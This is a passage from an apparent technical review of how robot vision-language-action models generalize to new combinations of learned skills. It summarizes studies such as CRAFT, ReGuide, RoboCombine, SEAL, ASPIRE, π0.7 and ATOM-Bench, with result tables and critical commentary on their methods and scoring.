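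Suppose the image shows the arm reaching for the yellow cube, and the original instruction was to put it on the yellow plate. If the new instruction changes only the plate, the arm should still reach for the yellow cube, so the recorded movement is still correct. If the new instruction is to move the green cube, the arm should change course. CRAFT then looks for a moment in another demonstration when the arm was picking up the green cube. It can't copy that movement unchanged, because the arm and the cubes are in different positions.

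CRAFT solves this by splitting what the network passes on to its movement-producing part. A skill representation, computed from the image and the instruction, stands for the current step, such as picking up the green cube. A state representation, computed from the image alone, captures the positions. CRAFT combines the skill representation from the changed instruction with the state representation from the borrowed moment, and trains the network to produce the movement recorded at that moment. The extra loss is

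$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cf}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|v(x_r;\,z_r,\,\tilde s_{\text{change}})-u_r\big\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\big\|v(x_i;\,z_i,\,\tilde s_{\text{keep}})-u_i\big\|^2$$

where $i$ is the original moment and $r$ the borrowed one, $z$ is a state representation, $x$ is the noisy chunk and $u$ is the correct direction from noise to movement. $\tilde s_{\text{change}}$ is the skill representation under an instruction that changes the current step, and $\tilde s_{\text{keep}}$ is the one under an instruction that changes only a later step. This loss leaves the movement-producing part of the network alone and trains only how the model reads the changed instruction.

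Another loss makes skill representations interchangeable between demonstrations of the same step. The network should still predict the right movement when it swaps in a representation from another demonstration of that step, but its prediction should get worse when the representation comes from a different step. The researchers had a vision-language model label the steps by marking where picking ends and placing begins.

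| Fine-tuning method | π0.5, trained / new pairs (%) | π0, trained / new pairs (%) | GR00T N1.7, trained / new pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, whole model | 100.0 / 8.4 | 100.0 / 2.8 | 98.8 / 1.1 |
| Small add-on to the vision-language part | 100.0 / 46.3 | 97.5 / 1.0 | 97.8 / 2.6 |
| Vision-language part frozen | 99.0 / 21.1 | 48.2 / 3.0 | 92.3 / 2.2 |
| Exaggerated instruction (Fang and colleagues) | 96.3 / 66.5 | 50.5 / 6.8 | 88.7 / 4.9 |
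| Steps learned separately, given one at a time | 100.0 / 25.7 | 99.5 / 12.7 | 99.7 / 13.1 |
| CRAFT | 99.0 / 84.2 | 94.0 / 64.3 | 99.0 / 72.1 |

After standard fine-tuning of the whole model, near-perfect success on the trained pairs barely predicted success on new ones. Changing less of the pretrained model helped π0.5 considerably but did not help the other two models. The improvement in π0.5 suggests that standard fine-tuning had overwritten something useful in that model.

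When the steps were learned separately, the robot got "pick the yellow cube" and then "place it on the green plate" as two instructions, so it didn't have to work out the order. It still failed at least 74% of the time. One possible reason is that every cube taken to the green plate in the demonstrations was green and started nearby, so the placing step had never started with the robot holding a yellow cube on the other side of the table. π0 did much better when Li switched its instructions midway, but the demonstrations for those tasks were more varied.

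Both parts of CRAFT's extra loss were necessary. π0.5's success rate on new pairs was 0.4% when training used only changes to later steps, 14.7% with only changes to the current step, and 84.2% with both. For GR00T, the rates were 5.3%, 12.1% and 72.1%. Without any changed instructions, neither model exceeded about 6%. These results are strong evidence that the gain came from the changed instructions and not from the new network design.

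The absolute scores are probably a little high, because the researchers saved several versions of each model during training, then used the same trials on the new pairs both to choose the best version and to score it. They did this for every method, so it can't account for such large differences between them. CRAFT's training includes the instructions for the held-out pairs, but no demonstrations of them. The test therefore shows that a robot can learn to carry out an undemonstrated pair if its designers can list that pair in advance, which is easier than handling an instruction that training never included.

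CRAFT also improved generalization on a real robot arm. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of each matching pair and tested every pair five times. With standard fine-tuning, the arm succeeded in 19 of 20 trials on the trained pairs and 9 of 60 on the new ones. When told to put the blue cube on the green plate, it picked up the blue cube but put it on the blue plate. With CRAFT, it succeeded in 19 of 20 trials on the trained pairs and 43 of 60 on the new ones.

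### Adding a third step

In a harder version, the robot picks up a cube, places it on a plate and presses a button. Each object comes in red and blue, which gives eight combinations. The demonstrations covered only the all-red and all-blue combinations, and the test used the other six.

| Model | Standard fine-tuning, trained / new (%) | CRAFT, trained / new (%) |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 100.0 / 0.7 | 99.7 / 62.6 |
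| π0 | 99.7 / 0.3 | 95.3 / 40.7 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 97.7 / 1.1 | 99.3 / 31.9 |

CRAFT again helped a lot, but the gap between trained and new combinations was still 37 to 67 percentage points. The extra step explains some of the drop from the two-step test. If each step succeeded as often as in the new two-step pairs and failures were independent, we would expect success rates of about 77% for π0.5, 52% for π0 and 61% for GR00T. All three did worse, and GR00T did far worse. This comparison is rough because the two tests use different numbers of objects and demonstrations.

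GR00T's successes came mostly from two of the six combinations: a red cube with a blue plate and blue button, and a blue cube with a red plate and red button. In both, the plate and button are the same color, as they were in every demonstration. GR00T may have learned the plate and button steps as a unit and recombined only the cube with them. π0.5's successes were spread more evenly across the combinations.

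CRAFT also requires the steps to come in the same order every time, so it doesn't cover instructions that chain two whole tasks in varying orders.

### Correcting the robot while it works

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Where, Preserving How*, left the policy unchanged and added a program that corrects it at run time. They reasoned that a robot completes a step only if it gets to the right object or destination and then handles it properly, so

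$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \Pr(\text{right place}) \times \Pr(\text{success} \mid \text{right place})$$

If new combinations mainly reduce the first factor, moving the arm to the right place and letting the policy finish the task should be enough.

The program ReGuide gets the position of the instructed object from a separate detector. To see where the arm is heading, it adds up the policy's planned movements. If the arm is going to the wrong object, approaching at an unusable angle or making no progress, ReGuide takes over. It moves the arm to a position and angle from which a grasp began in the demonstrations, discards the remaining planned movements and returns control to the policy. It does much the same for destinations when the arm is carrying something.

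The simulated test has 16 tasks, each run 50 times. Each task makes one change to a LIBERO task from training: a different destination, a different target object, a different scene, or an object that the robot has never handled.

| Model | New destination, alone / with ReGuide (%) | All 16 new tasks, alone / with ReGuide (%) | Trained tasks, alone / with ReGuide (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 40.5 / 96.0 | 39.0 / 94.5 | 94.0 / 94.2 |
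| OpenVLA-OFT | 13.5 / 87.0 | 14.0 / 70.8 | 97.6 / 96.8 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 14.5 / 69.0 | 13.0 / 69.1 | 94.6 / 94.2 |

In these runs, ReGuide received exact object positions from the simulator. When ReGuide had to locate the objects with cameras, π0.5's success rate on the new tasks was 87.5%, still more than double its rate without ReGuide.

A real robot arm running π0.5 learned three pick-and-place tasks and two pushing tasks from 250 demonstrations. On new pairings of familiar objects and destinations, it succeeded in 7 of 80 trials without ReGuide and 73 of 80 with it. On the new pushing tasks, it succeeded in 0 of 20 trials without ReGuide and all 20 with it.

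To test how much the policy contributes beyond ReGuide, Zhang and colleagues replaced the policy's movements after the first handback with a fixed routine that lowers the hand and closes the gripper. π0.5's success on the new tasks fell from 94.5% to 38.1%, so success depended heavily on the policy's own grasping and placing skills. ReGuide also helps after it hands back control, by keeping the arm within the range of the demonstrated movements and sometimes finishing a release. Without this help, success was 84.6%.

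This supports Li's conclusion that the robot still has the skills even when it fails to combine them. However, ReGuide doesn't teach the policy to combine them. The program itself identifies the object and destination in the instruction, and it has to intervene on most of the new tasks. It also can't supply a skill that the policy lacks. With ReGuide, π0.5 succeeded with a moka pot in 49 of 50 trials, while OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T each succeeded in only 2, and most of their failures came after the arm had reached the right place.

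## Robots told to do two familiar tasks in one instruction

An instruction can join two whole tasks, as in "place the cup on the coaster, then place the bread in the basket". A robot may do each task reliably on its own and still fail at the pair, because it has to start the second task from the state the first one leaves behind.

Zhang and colleagues built the RoboCombine benchmark to test this. It has 50 single tasks and 19 ordered pairs, and none of the pairs appears in the standard training data. The tasks come from RoboTwin, a simulation of a two-armed robot. In 15 of the pairs, the robot picks up, places or arranges things twice. In the other four, it places something and then turns a switch. Each model gets 20 trials per pair, or 380 in total.

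The main score is ordered success, the share of trials in which the robot completes both tasks in the instructed order. It equals the success rate on the first task multiplied by transition conversion, the rate at which the second task succeeds once the first has. If a task usually succeeds 85% of the time but only 10% of the time after a successful first task, something about coming second has made it harder.

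### Training on complete pairs

Zhang and colleagues took a model trained on single tasks and trained it further on a mixture of single tasks and demonstrations of complete two-task sequences. The model then succeeded in 40.0% of trials on combinations it had trained on (set A), 15.0% on new combinations that partly overlapped with those (set B), and 4.4% on combinations with no such overlap (set C).

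A test on a real two-armed robot, divided in the same way, makes it unlikely that those three numbers simply reflect a harder set C. The robot ran π0.5, trained on 16 tasks such as opening a drawer, moving a persimmon from one plate to another and pressing a button. The test had 13 sequences of two to five tasks. Every sequence in set B combines tasks from set A with tasks that aren't in set A. For example, "open the drawer, then close the drawer" shares only the opening with set A. The sequences in set C share only their last step with set A, pressing a purple stop button.

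The robot attempted each sequence five times, and each run was scored by how far the robot got. In a two-task sequence, a run scores 0.5 for completing the first task, 0.7 for switching to the second and 1 for completing both. The averages for each set follow.

| Method | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole instruction, trained on single tasks | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Whole instruction, also trained on set A | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
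| One task at a time, automatic switching | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| One task at a time, perfect switching | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

The robot did best on set C when given one task at a time, so set C's sequences can't have been the hardest. Training on complete sequences improved performance on set B but worsened it on set C. The model had apparently learned particular sequences and some variations on them, and lost part of its ability to follow other instructions.

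### Locating the failure

Zhang and colleagues also give the robot one task at a time, to diagnose failures. A language model splits the instruction into a list of known tasks, and the policy receives only the current one. A small network estimates from the camera image how far the task has progressed. When the estimate passes a threshold, the policy finishes the chunk of movements it has already planned and then receives the next task.

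This gives three parts that the experimenters can replace one after another:

1. They supply the correct list of tasks in the correct order. Any improvement over the predicted list measures the cost of misreading the instruction.
2. They also take the moment to switch from the simulator. A further improvement measures the cost of switching too early or too late.
3. They keep the order and timing perfect and replace the policy with a better one. What improves now must have been a failure to carry out the movements.

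The table gives results for four models with whole instructions and with the first two kinds of help. The "expected" column is the square of each model's average success rate on RoboTwin's 50 single tasks, following the product rule for two tasks.

| Model | Single tasks (%) | Expected for pairs (%) | Whole instruction (%) | Correct order (%) | Correct order and timing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
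| Motus | 88.7 | 79 | 10.0 | 17.4 | 19.7 |
| FastWAM | 91.9 | 84 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 6.1 |
| LingBot-VLA | 86.5 | 75 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| π0.5 | 82.7 | 68 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

Even with perfect order and timing, every model fell at least 59 points short of the expected figure. Perfect timing added little, and Motus's gain from it could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.44). Single-task scores poorly predicted which model would do best on pairs. FastWAM had the highest single-task score of the four but completed less than a third as many pairs as Motus.

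The averages hide large differences between pairs. With full help, Motus put the cup on the coaster and then the bread in the basket in 75% of trials, not far below the 90% predicted from its success rates on those two tasks. It never managed to place a fan on a pad and then turn a switch, although the prediction was 76%. Success on the second task can depend on which task comes first, since Motus turned the switch in 35% of trials when the first task was putting bread in a basket.

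### Starting where the last task ended

Zhang and colleagues call the underlying problem the start-state gap. Demonstrations of a single task begin with the robot in a standard pose and the objects in a typical arrangement, but at the handoff between two tasks, the arms can be anywhere and at least one object has already moved.

To fix this, they trained each skill from more varied starting states. They collected states from the late parts of successful single-task demonstrations, when the arms are extended and the objects have moved. For each skill, they kept the states from which that skill was still possible and generated new demonstrations from them. They then trained π0.5 on equal amounts of data from standard and varied starts, with no demonstration containing two tasks in a row.

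They compared this with two alternatives. One was training from randomly perturbed starts, which may be physically unrealistic. The other involved no extra training and simply returned the robot to its standard pose between tasks, leaving the objects where they were. All of the runs had perfect order and timing. (The first column of figures follows from dividing ordered success by transition conversion.)

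| Method | First task completed (%) | Transition conversion (%) | Ordered success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original π0.5 | 35.0 | 7.52 | 2.63 |
| Randomly perturbed starts | 33.7 | 12.50 | 4.21 |
| Robot returned to standard pose | 31.8 | 29.75 | 9.47 |
| Starts taken from demonstrations | 45.5 | 39.88 | 18.16 |

Returning the robot to its standard pose roughly quadrupled transition conversion, so the position of the arms was a large part of the problem. Realistic starts raised conversion further without needing a reset, and increased the number of task pairs with at least one success from 8 to 17 of 19. Random variety had little effect.

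However, the handoff can't explain all the failures. The first task has no handoff before it, yet the original π0.5 completed it in only 35% of trials, compared with an average of 83% for single tasks. Even if the policy had then completed the second task 83% of the time, ordered success would have been only 29%. First-task success may have been low partly because a scene for two tasks contains extra objects, which could mislead a policy with a vision shortcut. The varied starts also raised first-task success, so part of their benefit was probably a general tolerance for unfamiliar scenes. If first-task success had stayed at 35%, the higher rate of completing the second task after the first would have brought ordered success to about 14%.

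The problem was also much smaller on the real robot, where varied starts raised average progress over all 13 sequences only from 0.75 to 0.80. For the five two-task sequences, the progress scores with perfect switching imply that the robot completed 17 of 25 runs, compared with 16 expected from its single-task success rates. The samples are small (each single-task rate comes from ten trials), but they show no sign of a handoff problem. The choice of tasks may explain this. A robot can only learn to take a persimmon out of a drawer from demonstrations in which the drawer is already open, so "open the drawer" leads to a state it has seen in training.

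### Longer chains

Results from longer sequences also suggest that how much performance drops when a robot switches tasks depends on the tasks. In *Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used five simulated environments to test instructions with 6 to 18 sub-tasks, such as repeatedly covering and uncovering blocks. Training used single instructions and short demonstrations. The score is the average number of sub-tasks the robot completes in order before its first failure.

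If each of $n$ sub-tasks succeeds independently with probability $p$, the expected number is

$$p + p^2 + \dots + p^n$$

π0.5 succeeded at 85.0% of single tasks, which predicts an average of about 4.7 sub-tasks over these five environments. With the whole instruction, it completed 0.93. With a system called Orchestra, which gave it one sub-task at a time, it completed 3.60. Wen and colleagues then trained a version of π0.5 that also receives the positions of the relevant objects and the last few camera images. This version succeeded at 95.2% of single tasks, which predicts about 8.6 sub-tasks, and completed 7.35.

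Most of the loss therefore came from giving the policy the whole instruction at once. Sub-tasks attempted in a sequence still succeeded about nine percentage points less often than they did alone, with either version of the policy. That drop is far smaller than the one in RoboCombine, perhaps because each environment repeats a few operations on the same objects, so the end of one operation looks much like the usual start of another.

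As in RoboCombine, timing hardly mattered. When the simulator supplied the exact moment to switch, the average rose only from 7.350 to 7.374. Training a policy on demonstrations of complete instructions was no substitute for Orchestra. Given the whole instruction, that policy completed an average of only 1.50 sub-tasks.

Household tasks are much harder, since the robot has to move between rooms. Rui, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*, tested skills based on π0.5 in a simulated home. Starting from states saved from demonstrations, the robot picked up objects in 28 of 29 trials, placed them on surfaces in 6 of 6 and reached the right location in 27 of 35. The researchers then chained the skills to do ten chores, with plans of 4 to 26 steps. On average the robot completed 19.5% of the plan, and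 it almost never finished a chore.

The success rate across all the skills tested separately was 87%. At that rate, a robot that stopped at its first failure would complete about 45% of these plans on average, and this robot was allowed to retry. The comparison is rough because the plans use the skills in different proportions from the separate tests and are scored by different criteria, but the gap is still wide.

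The robot also failed when it completed one task but ended up badly placed for the next. A robot told to go to a can may stop where the can is visible but out of reach, and opening a door may turn the robot so that the next object is out of view. Rui and colleagues therefore counted a move as complete only if the target was within arm's reach. This exposed 12 more failed handoffs and led the robot to reposition itself 25 more times, and it now completed the chore of turning on a radio. More often, though, the robot ran out of time trying to reach a suitable position, which a stricter check could not have fixed.

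### A correct plan and the wrong object

In these systems, a separate program gives the policy its next task. A policy can also write the plan itself. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained π0 to alternate between writing and moving. Before each step, it writes the full plan, the steps completed so far and the current step. Google's Gemini model produced the training text by dividing the demonstration videos into steps.

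The test instructions recombine objects from training. For example, the demonstrations include putting the alphabet soup and the tomato sauce in a basket, and putting the orange juice in a basket. In the test, the robot must put both the orange juice and the tomato sauce in the basket. It starts from scenes it has seen in training, so it doesn't face the common difficulty of an unfamiliar scene.

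Wu and colleagues found that the robot's written plans were usually right and the problem was its movements. On trained tasks, with the smallest training set, every plan was correct, and most failures came from the movements. In a typical error, the robot wrote "pick up the soup" and then grasped the cream cheese.

Their method, SEAL, compares the movements with the plan before the robot carries them out:

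1. The policy writes the next step of its plan.
2. It then generates ten possible sequences of movements for that step, and a simulator works out where each one leads.
3. GPT-4o looks at images of each outcome and judges whether it fulfils the written step.
4. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

The experiments used three training sets of LIBERO tasks, with 50 runs of each new combination. The larger training sets had more test combinations, so the rows of this table are not directly comparable.

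| Training tasks | New combinations tested | π0 without a plan (%) | With a plan (%) | With a plan and checking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 long tasks | 2 | 14 | 18 | 16 |
| The same, plus basket tasks | 9 | 11 | 23 | 26 |
| All of LIBERO-100 | 13 | 16 | 38 | 53 |

On the orange juice and tomato sauce task, the model trained on LIBERO-100 succeeded 76% of the time with a plan and 88% with checking, compared with 22% for π0 without a plan.

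Checking can only choose among the movements the policy proposes, so it didn't help the model trained on ten tasks. That model almost never put both the soup and the butter in the basket, even with checking. After training on all 100 tasks, the model did so 42% of the time without checking and 60% with it.

Wu and colleagues don't report success rates for single objects, so the product rule can't be applied here. A better comparison is with the three trained tasks that also put two objects in the basket. These are just as long as the new pairs, so the shortfall on the new pairs must come from something other than length. Without checking, the model trained on LIBERO-100 averaged 95% on the three trained pairs and 43% on the nine new basket pairs. With checking, it averaged 100% and 60%.

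Success also varied with the objects named. Replacing the orange juice with milk in the instruction reduced success with checking from 88% to 4%. Milk and butter also scored 4%, while orange juice and butter scored 60%. Because success depended so much on which drink the instruction named, combining two objects was probably not the main difficulty.

SEAL predicts outcomes with the same simulator in which the robot acts, so its predictions are as good as they can be. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings, which would introduce errors. The judge also makes mistakes, especially about whether the gripper is holding something.

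### Chaining skills in a program

A language model can also write a program for the robot instead of using a learned movement policy. In *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the program calls ready-made routines that find an object in the camera image, choose a grasp and plan a path for the arm. To chain two tasks, the model writes the code for one after the code for the other. The path planner works from wherever the arm is, so an unusual arm position should matter less than it does for a policy trained from standard starting positions.

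ASPIRE improves its programs by trial and error. It records the inputs, results and images for every routine a program calls. After a failure, the language model reads this record, finds the call that went wrong and rewrites the code. In one case, the robot detected a radio on a table but never approached it. The record showed that the path planner had rejected each target position for being too close to the table, so the model rewrote the program to try other directions.

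Successful repairs go into a library of skills, which are notes for later tasks. Each note describes a type of failure, when the repair applies and how to make it, often with a code sketch. Before a note is added, a separate agent must use it to reproduce the success.

To test whether these skills carry over to longer tasks, Lu and colleagues built a library from the 90 mostly shorter tasks of LIBERO-90. Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote one program for each of 20 unseen long tasks from LIBERO-Pro, a modified version of LIBERO. It had no chance to debug the programs, and the robot ran each one in 50 different layouts. Half of the tasks move the objects to new positions, and the other half change what the instruction asks for.

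The programs succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 5% for π0.5 and 4% for an earlier program-writing system that could retry. Most of this success depended on the library of skills, as the programs succeeded 5% of the time with an empty library, 14% with skills from 25 tasks and 22% with skills from 50.

Success rates for individual tasks were often near 0% or 100%, because a mistake in the program can make every run fail. The robot turned on the stove and put a moka pot on it in all 50 layouts with moved objects, but never managed to put a mug in the microwave and close the door. Adding skills could also lower success, which on one task fell from 52% with the 25-task library to 26% with the full one.

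Three of the changed instructions match ones that Wu and colleagues tested, although the layouts may differ.

| Put both in the basket | π0 with a plan (%) | π0 with a plan and checking (%) | ASPIRE, no debugging (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cream cheese and tomato sauce | 30 | 82 | 70 |
| Alphabet soup and butter | 42 | 60 | 86 |
| Ketchup and cream cheese | 50 | 74 | 70 |

On these pairs of tasks, a program written once did about as well as a trained policy that could test ten attempts in a simulator at every step.

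Success is much higher when the language model can debug its program for each task. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 97.9% on the 20 long tasks. It practised each task in 15 layouts before being tested in 50 others, so this is no longer a zero-shot test of new combinations, but it does show whether two tasks are harder to program together than separately. Lu and colleagues also report success rates for putting a single object in the basket, so the two-object results can be compared with the product rule. The averages below cover 20 tasks with one object and six with two, all after debugging but without ASPIRE's additional search over alternative programs.

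| Language model | One object (%) | Expected for two (%) | Two objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97 | 93 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99 | 99 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99 | 98 | 97 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99 | 98 | 88 |

Opus 5.5 succeeded on two-object tasks almost exactly as often as the product rule predicts. Opus 4.6 fell short of the prediction, mostly because its program succeeded only 22% of the time on one task, which involved soup and tomato sauce in new positions.

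Programs can still fail at a handoff because of the state of the objects rather than the arm. In a separate set of runs, Opus 5's program for the microwave task grasped the mug by the rim, so the mug fitted through the opening only on its side. The handle stuck out and the door jammed, and the program succeeded 16% of the time. Opus 5.5's program held the mug by the handle and slid it in upright, which left room for the door to close, and succeeded 96% of the time.

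## π0.7 and other robot models trained on broad data

Researchers trained the robot models in the last two sections on broad data, then fine-tuned them on a narrow set of tasks, which can encourage the vision shortcut. If this fine-tuning causes the failures, a model that works without it should recombine goals better. π0.7, which Physical Intelligence released in April 2026, is meant to be such a model.

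### What π0.7 learns from

π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters. About 4 billion come from Gemma 3, an open vision-language model from Google, and another 860 million produce the movements, by the same noise-to-movement method as in π0. Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, trained it on demonstrations from many kinds of robot, public robot data sets, videos filmed from a person's point of view, and images and text from the web. They also kept data that developers often throw away, such as clumsy demonstrations, failures and recordings of earlier models at work.

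Mixing good and bad data creates a problem. Suppose $m$ describes how well a recorded robot did its task. A policy that sees only the observation $o$ and the instruction $\ell$ learns an average over all the recordings,

$$\pi(a\mid o,\ell)=\sum_m p(m\mid o,\ell)\,\pi(a\mid o,\ell,m),$$

and so reproduces some of the bad movements. If the prompt includes $m$ during training, the policy can learn the good and bad versions separately, and its users can then ask for the good one.

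π0.7's prompt therefore contains much more than the task. While the robot peels vegetables, for example, the prompt might give the current step ("pick up the peeler"), a target length for the whole episode, a quality score of 5 out of 5, and a label saying that the robot makes no mistakes. It can also include pictures of what the cameras should see at the end of the step. Ai and colleagues randomly left out parts of the prompt during training, so the model can work with any subset of them.

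Each addition could help with new combinations. Step-by-step instructions divide a new task into pieces that the robot may have practised in other tasks. Quality labels make it safe to train on failures, which leave arms and objects in unusual positions. Training on these positions might prepare the robot for the handoff states that caused major problems in RoboCombine.

The pictures come from a separate 14-billion-parameter model that was already trained on web images and video, so it may be able to draw a plate in a fridge even if no robot has ever put one there. π0.7 then has to reach the state in the picture, which is easier than working out what the instruction means in the scene. The system draws new pictures when the step changes or after four seconds.

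### Four kinds of novelty

The experiments with π0.7 test several kinds of generalization, and only the last row of this table is mainly about new combinations of skills.

| What is new | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Requests such as "pick up the fruit on the largest plate" | π0.5 and π0.6 also handled ordinary wording, but π0.7 did better on unusual wording |
| Rooms | 14 sequences of three to six instructions in four unfamiliar kitchens and two unfamiliar bedrooms | π0.7 followed far more instructions than π0.5 or π0.6 |
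| Robot | Folding a shirt with heavy industrial arms that had no laundry data | 80% success, compared with 80.6% for expert human operators trying this for the first time |
| Combination of skills | Reversed routines, new short tasks and unfamiliar kitchen appliances | π0.7 did better than π0.5 and π0.6 on the reversed routines and appliances |

Ai and colleagues plot the results for the new combinations as bar charts without stating the number of trials, so readers can't judge how much a difference between two individual tasks means. Overall, they report success rates of 60% to 80% on new tasks and on new pairings of a task with a robot, and often above 90% on familiar tasks.

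The new short tasks included pressing the plunger of a French press, scooping rice into a cooker, wiping headphones and spinning a desk fan. The researchers had collected no robot data for any of them, but π0.7 could do them from a direct instruction. The generated pictures made little difference on these tasks.

### Instructions that go against habit

Two tests resemble the earlier experiments on the vision shortcut. In the training data, robots clearing a table put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. Ai and colleagues asked for the reverse, with seven dishes and utensils in the bin and five pieces of rubbish in the tub. Each object in the requested place earns a point, so a robot that sorts the objects as in the training data scores zero. π0.7 did much better than π0.5 and π0.6.

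In the other test, the robot had to move a plate of food from the microwave to the fridge, although the researchers had only collected data for the opposite direction. π0.7 needed the generated pictures to succeed. The image model could apparently predict what the task should look like, which the policy could not do from the words alone.

The scoring makes partial success on this task hard to interpret. Four of the six points are for opening and closing the two doors, which the ordinary task also requires. A robot could earn most of the points without moving the plate in the right direction.

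### The air fryer

In the best-known test of π0.7, a robot had to open an air fryer, put a sweet potato in it and close it. Given only the instruction "load a sweet potato into the air fryer", the robot did part of the task after a few false starts but didn't finish, according to Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026).

π0.7 did much better when a person talked it through the task. In Ai and colleagues' example, this took five instructions: grasp the handle with the left hand, open the fryer, pick up the sweet potato with the right hand, put it in, and close the fryer. The person chose the steps, their order and which hand to use, but π0.7 still had to carry out each step on an unfamiliar appliance. π0.5 and π0.6 did very poorly with the same kind of coaching.

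After several coached runs, the researchers trained a second model to give the instructions instead of the person, which required no new recordings of movements. The robot then did about as well on its own as it had with a coach, on this task and four others. However, the second model had learned the plan for each task from people coaching that same task, so this was no longer a zero-shot test of the whole system.

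The wording of instructions can greatly affect a robot's success. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can* quotes Shi, a researcher on the project, about an early air fryer experiment with a 5% success rate. After about half an hour of work on how to explain the task, the rate rose to 95%, so the robot must already have been capable of the movements. But the instructions were adjusted to the test, and a user's first attempt at explaining a task may go much worse.

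The main charts for the air fryer task show progress rather than success. The robot gets one point each for opening the fryer, picking up the sweet potato, putting it in and closing the fryer, so an average of 75% could mean that it finished most of its runs or that it did everything except close the fryer every time.

### Recombination or reuse

Physical Intelligence searched the training data for examples from which π0.7 could have learned about air fryers. It found two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer in a home, and some recordings from DROID, a public data set made with a different robot arm. The company describes these as quite different from what its robot did in the test, and sees the result as a sign that π0.7 combines skills from different sources.

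The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* disputes this. In the DROID video, the arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is very similar to the test. π0.7 may have largely recalled this example instead of combining separate skills.

The test is still valid with related recordings in the training data, since an unseen combination is supposed to have familiar parts, but the recordings affect how much of it was new. If robots in the training data had only closed air fryers, π0.7 would have had to open one and put food inside without an example of either step. The DROID recordings already included those two steps together, so the new elements were the sweet potato, the kitchen and the robot.

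Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be certain which tasks are new, because the data may contain a related skill under another label or as an incidental part of another task. They argue that recombining such skills is the essence of compositional generalization, and that the practical benefit is the same whether or not a task is entirely new, because users can ask for it without collecting data for it.

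That is a reasonable argument about usefulness, but the distinction matters for predicting which requests will work. If π0.7 needs a close match in its training data, users can't easily know whether one exists. Removing the air fryer recordings and retraining the model would directly test whether it needs such a match.

### Which parts of the training helped

Ai and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a larger scale. They trained one version of π0.7 without the fifth of the robot data that had the most diverse tasks, and another without a random fifth. Both versions had the same amount of data, but the one without the most diverse tasks did much worse on new short tasks, so the variety of the data matters as well as its quantity.

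This doesn't settle the dispute about reuse, because the most diverse fifth of the data is also likely to contain tasks similar to the unusual test tasks. Removing it may take away those similar tasks as well as general variety.

The researchers tested the quality labels by training eight models to fold laundry, four with the labels and four without. In each group, the models trained on the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of the demonstrations. With labels, performance kept improving as the data grew, even though the average quality of the demonstrations fell. Without labels, adding the worse demonstrations could reduce performance.

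Removing the labels also hurt performance on espresso making and box building, mostly by slowing the robot. However, all of these tasks were familiar. The labels may help with new combinations by making more varied data usable, but the experiments do not test this directly.

The evidence for the generated pictures is better. They helped with unusual wording, the coached appliance tasks and especially the reversed microwave task. But they help only if they show the right goal, and a later benchmark found that predicted images can be wrong in the same way as the robot's movements.

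### Combinations on real robots

Independent researchers tested other models, including π0.5, in 2026. In *ATOM-Bench*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on two real robots, one with a single arm and one with two. They fine-tuned each model on 15 simple tasks per robot, with 100 demonstrations of each task. Eight tasks taught physical skills, such as pouring, pushing or stacking, and seven taught ways of describing a goal, such as colour, size, number or "not red".

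On each robot, the models then had to do 12 new tasks that combined these parts, such as "Push the non-red block into the right marked area". Each model attempted each task ten times, for a total of 120 attempts per robot.

The "expected" column in this table uses the product rule. It multiplies a model's average success on physical skills by the square of its average success on descriptions, because most of the new tasks combine one physical skill with two kinds of description. Each cell lists the figure for the single-arm robot first and the two-armed robot second.

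| Model | Physical skills (%) | Descriptions (%) | Expected for combinations (%) | Actual (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 46.2 / 45.0 | 94.3 / 71.4 | 41 / 23 | 15.8 / 16.7 |
| Motus | 36.2 / 35.0 | 67.1 / 50.0 | 16 / 9 | 10.8 / 7.5 |
| LingBot-VLA | 37.5 / 26.2 | 54.3 / 21.4 | 11 / 1 | 3.3 / 0.0 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 28.8 / 23.8 | 57.1 / 27.1 | 9 / 2 | 3.3 / 1.7 |
| SmolVLA | 17.5 / 10.0 | 11.4 / 5.7 | 0 / 0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

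π0.5 did far worse than expected with one arm, so it had real trouble combining what it had learned. With two arms, its weakness on the separate parts explains most of the low score. The other models were so unreliable on the parts that their low scores on combinations reveal little. These comparisons are rough, because the description tasks also require the robot to handle objects, so the product rule counts some failures twice and probably predicts too little success.

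Wu and colleagues attribute more of the failures to combining. They measure this with what they call the compositional failure share,

$$\frac{\max(0,\,A-P)}{1-P},$$

where $P$ is the share of steps that the robot completes in the combined task, and $A$ is its average share of steps completed in tasks that test the parts separately. For π0.5, this comes to 74% with one arm and 57% with two.

Using an average for $A$ probably makes these figures too high. If a task has three parts that succeed 50%, 90% and 90% of the time, the average is 77%, but all three succeed together only about 40% of the time. A robot can therefore fall well short of the average without having any special difficulty with combinations. (The measure gives credit for partial progress, so the product rule doesn't apply to it exactly.)

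### Changing the target in the same scene

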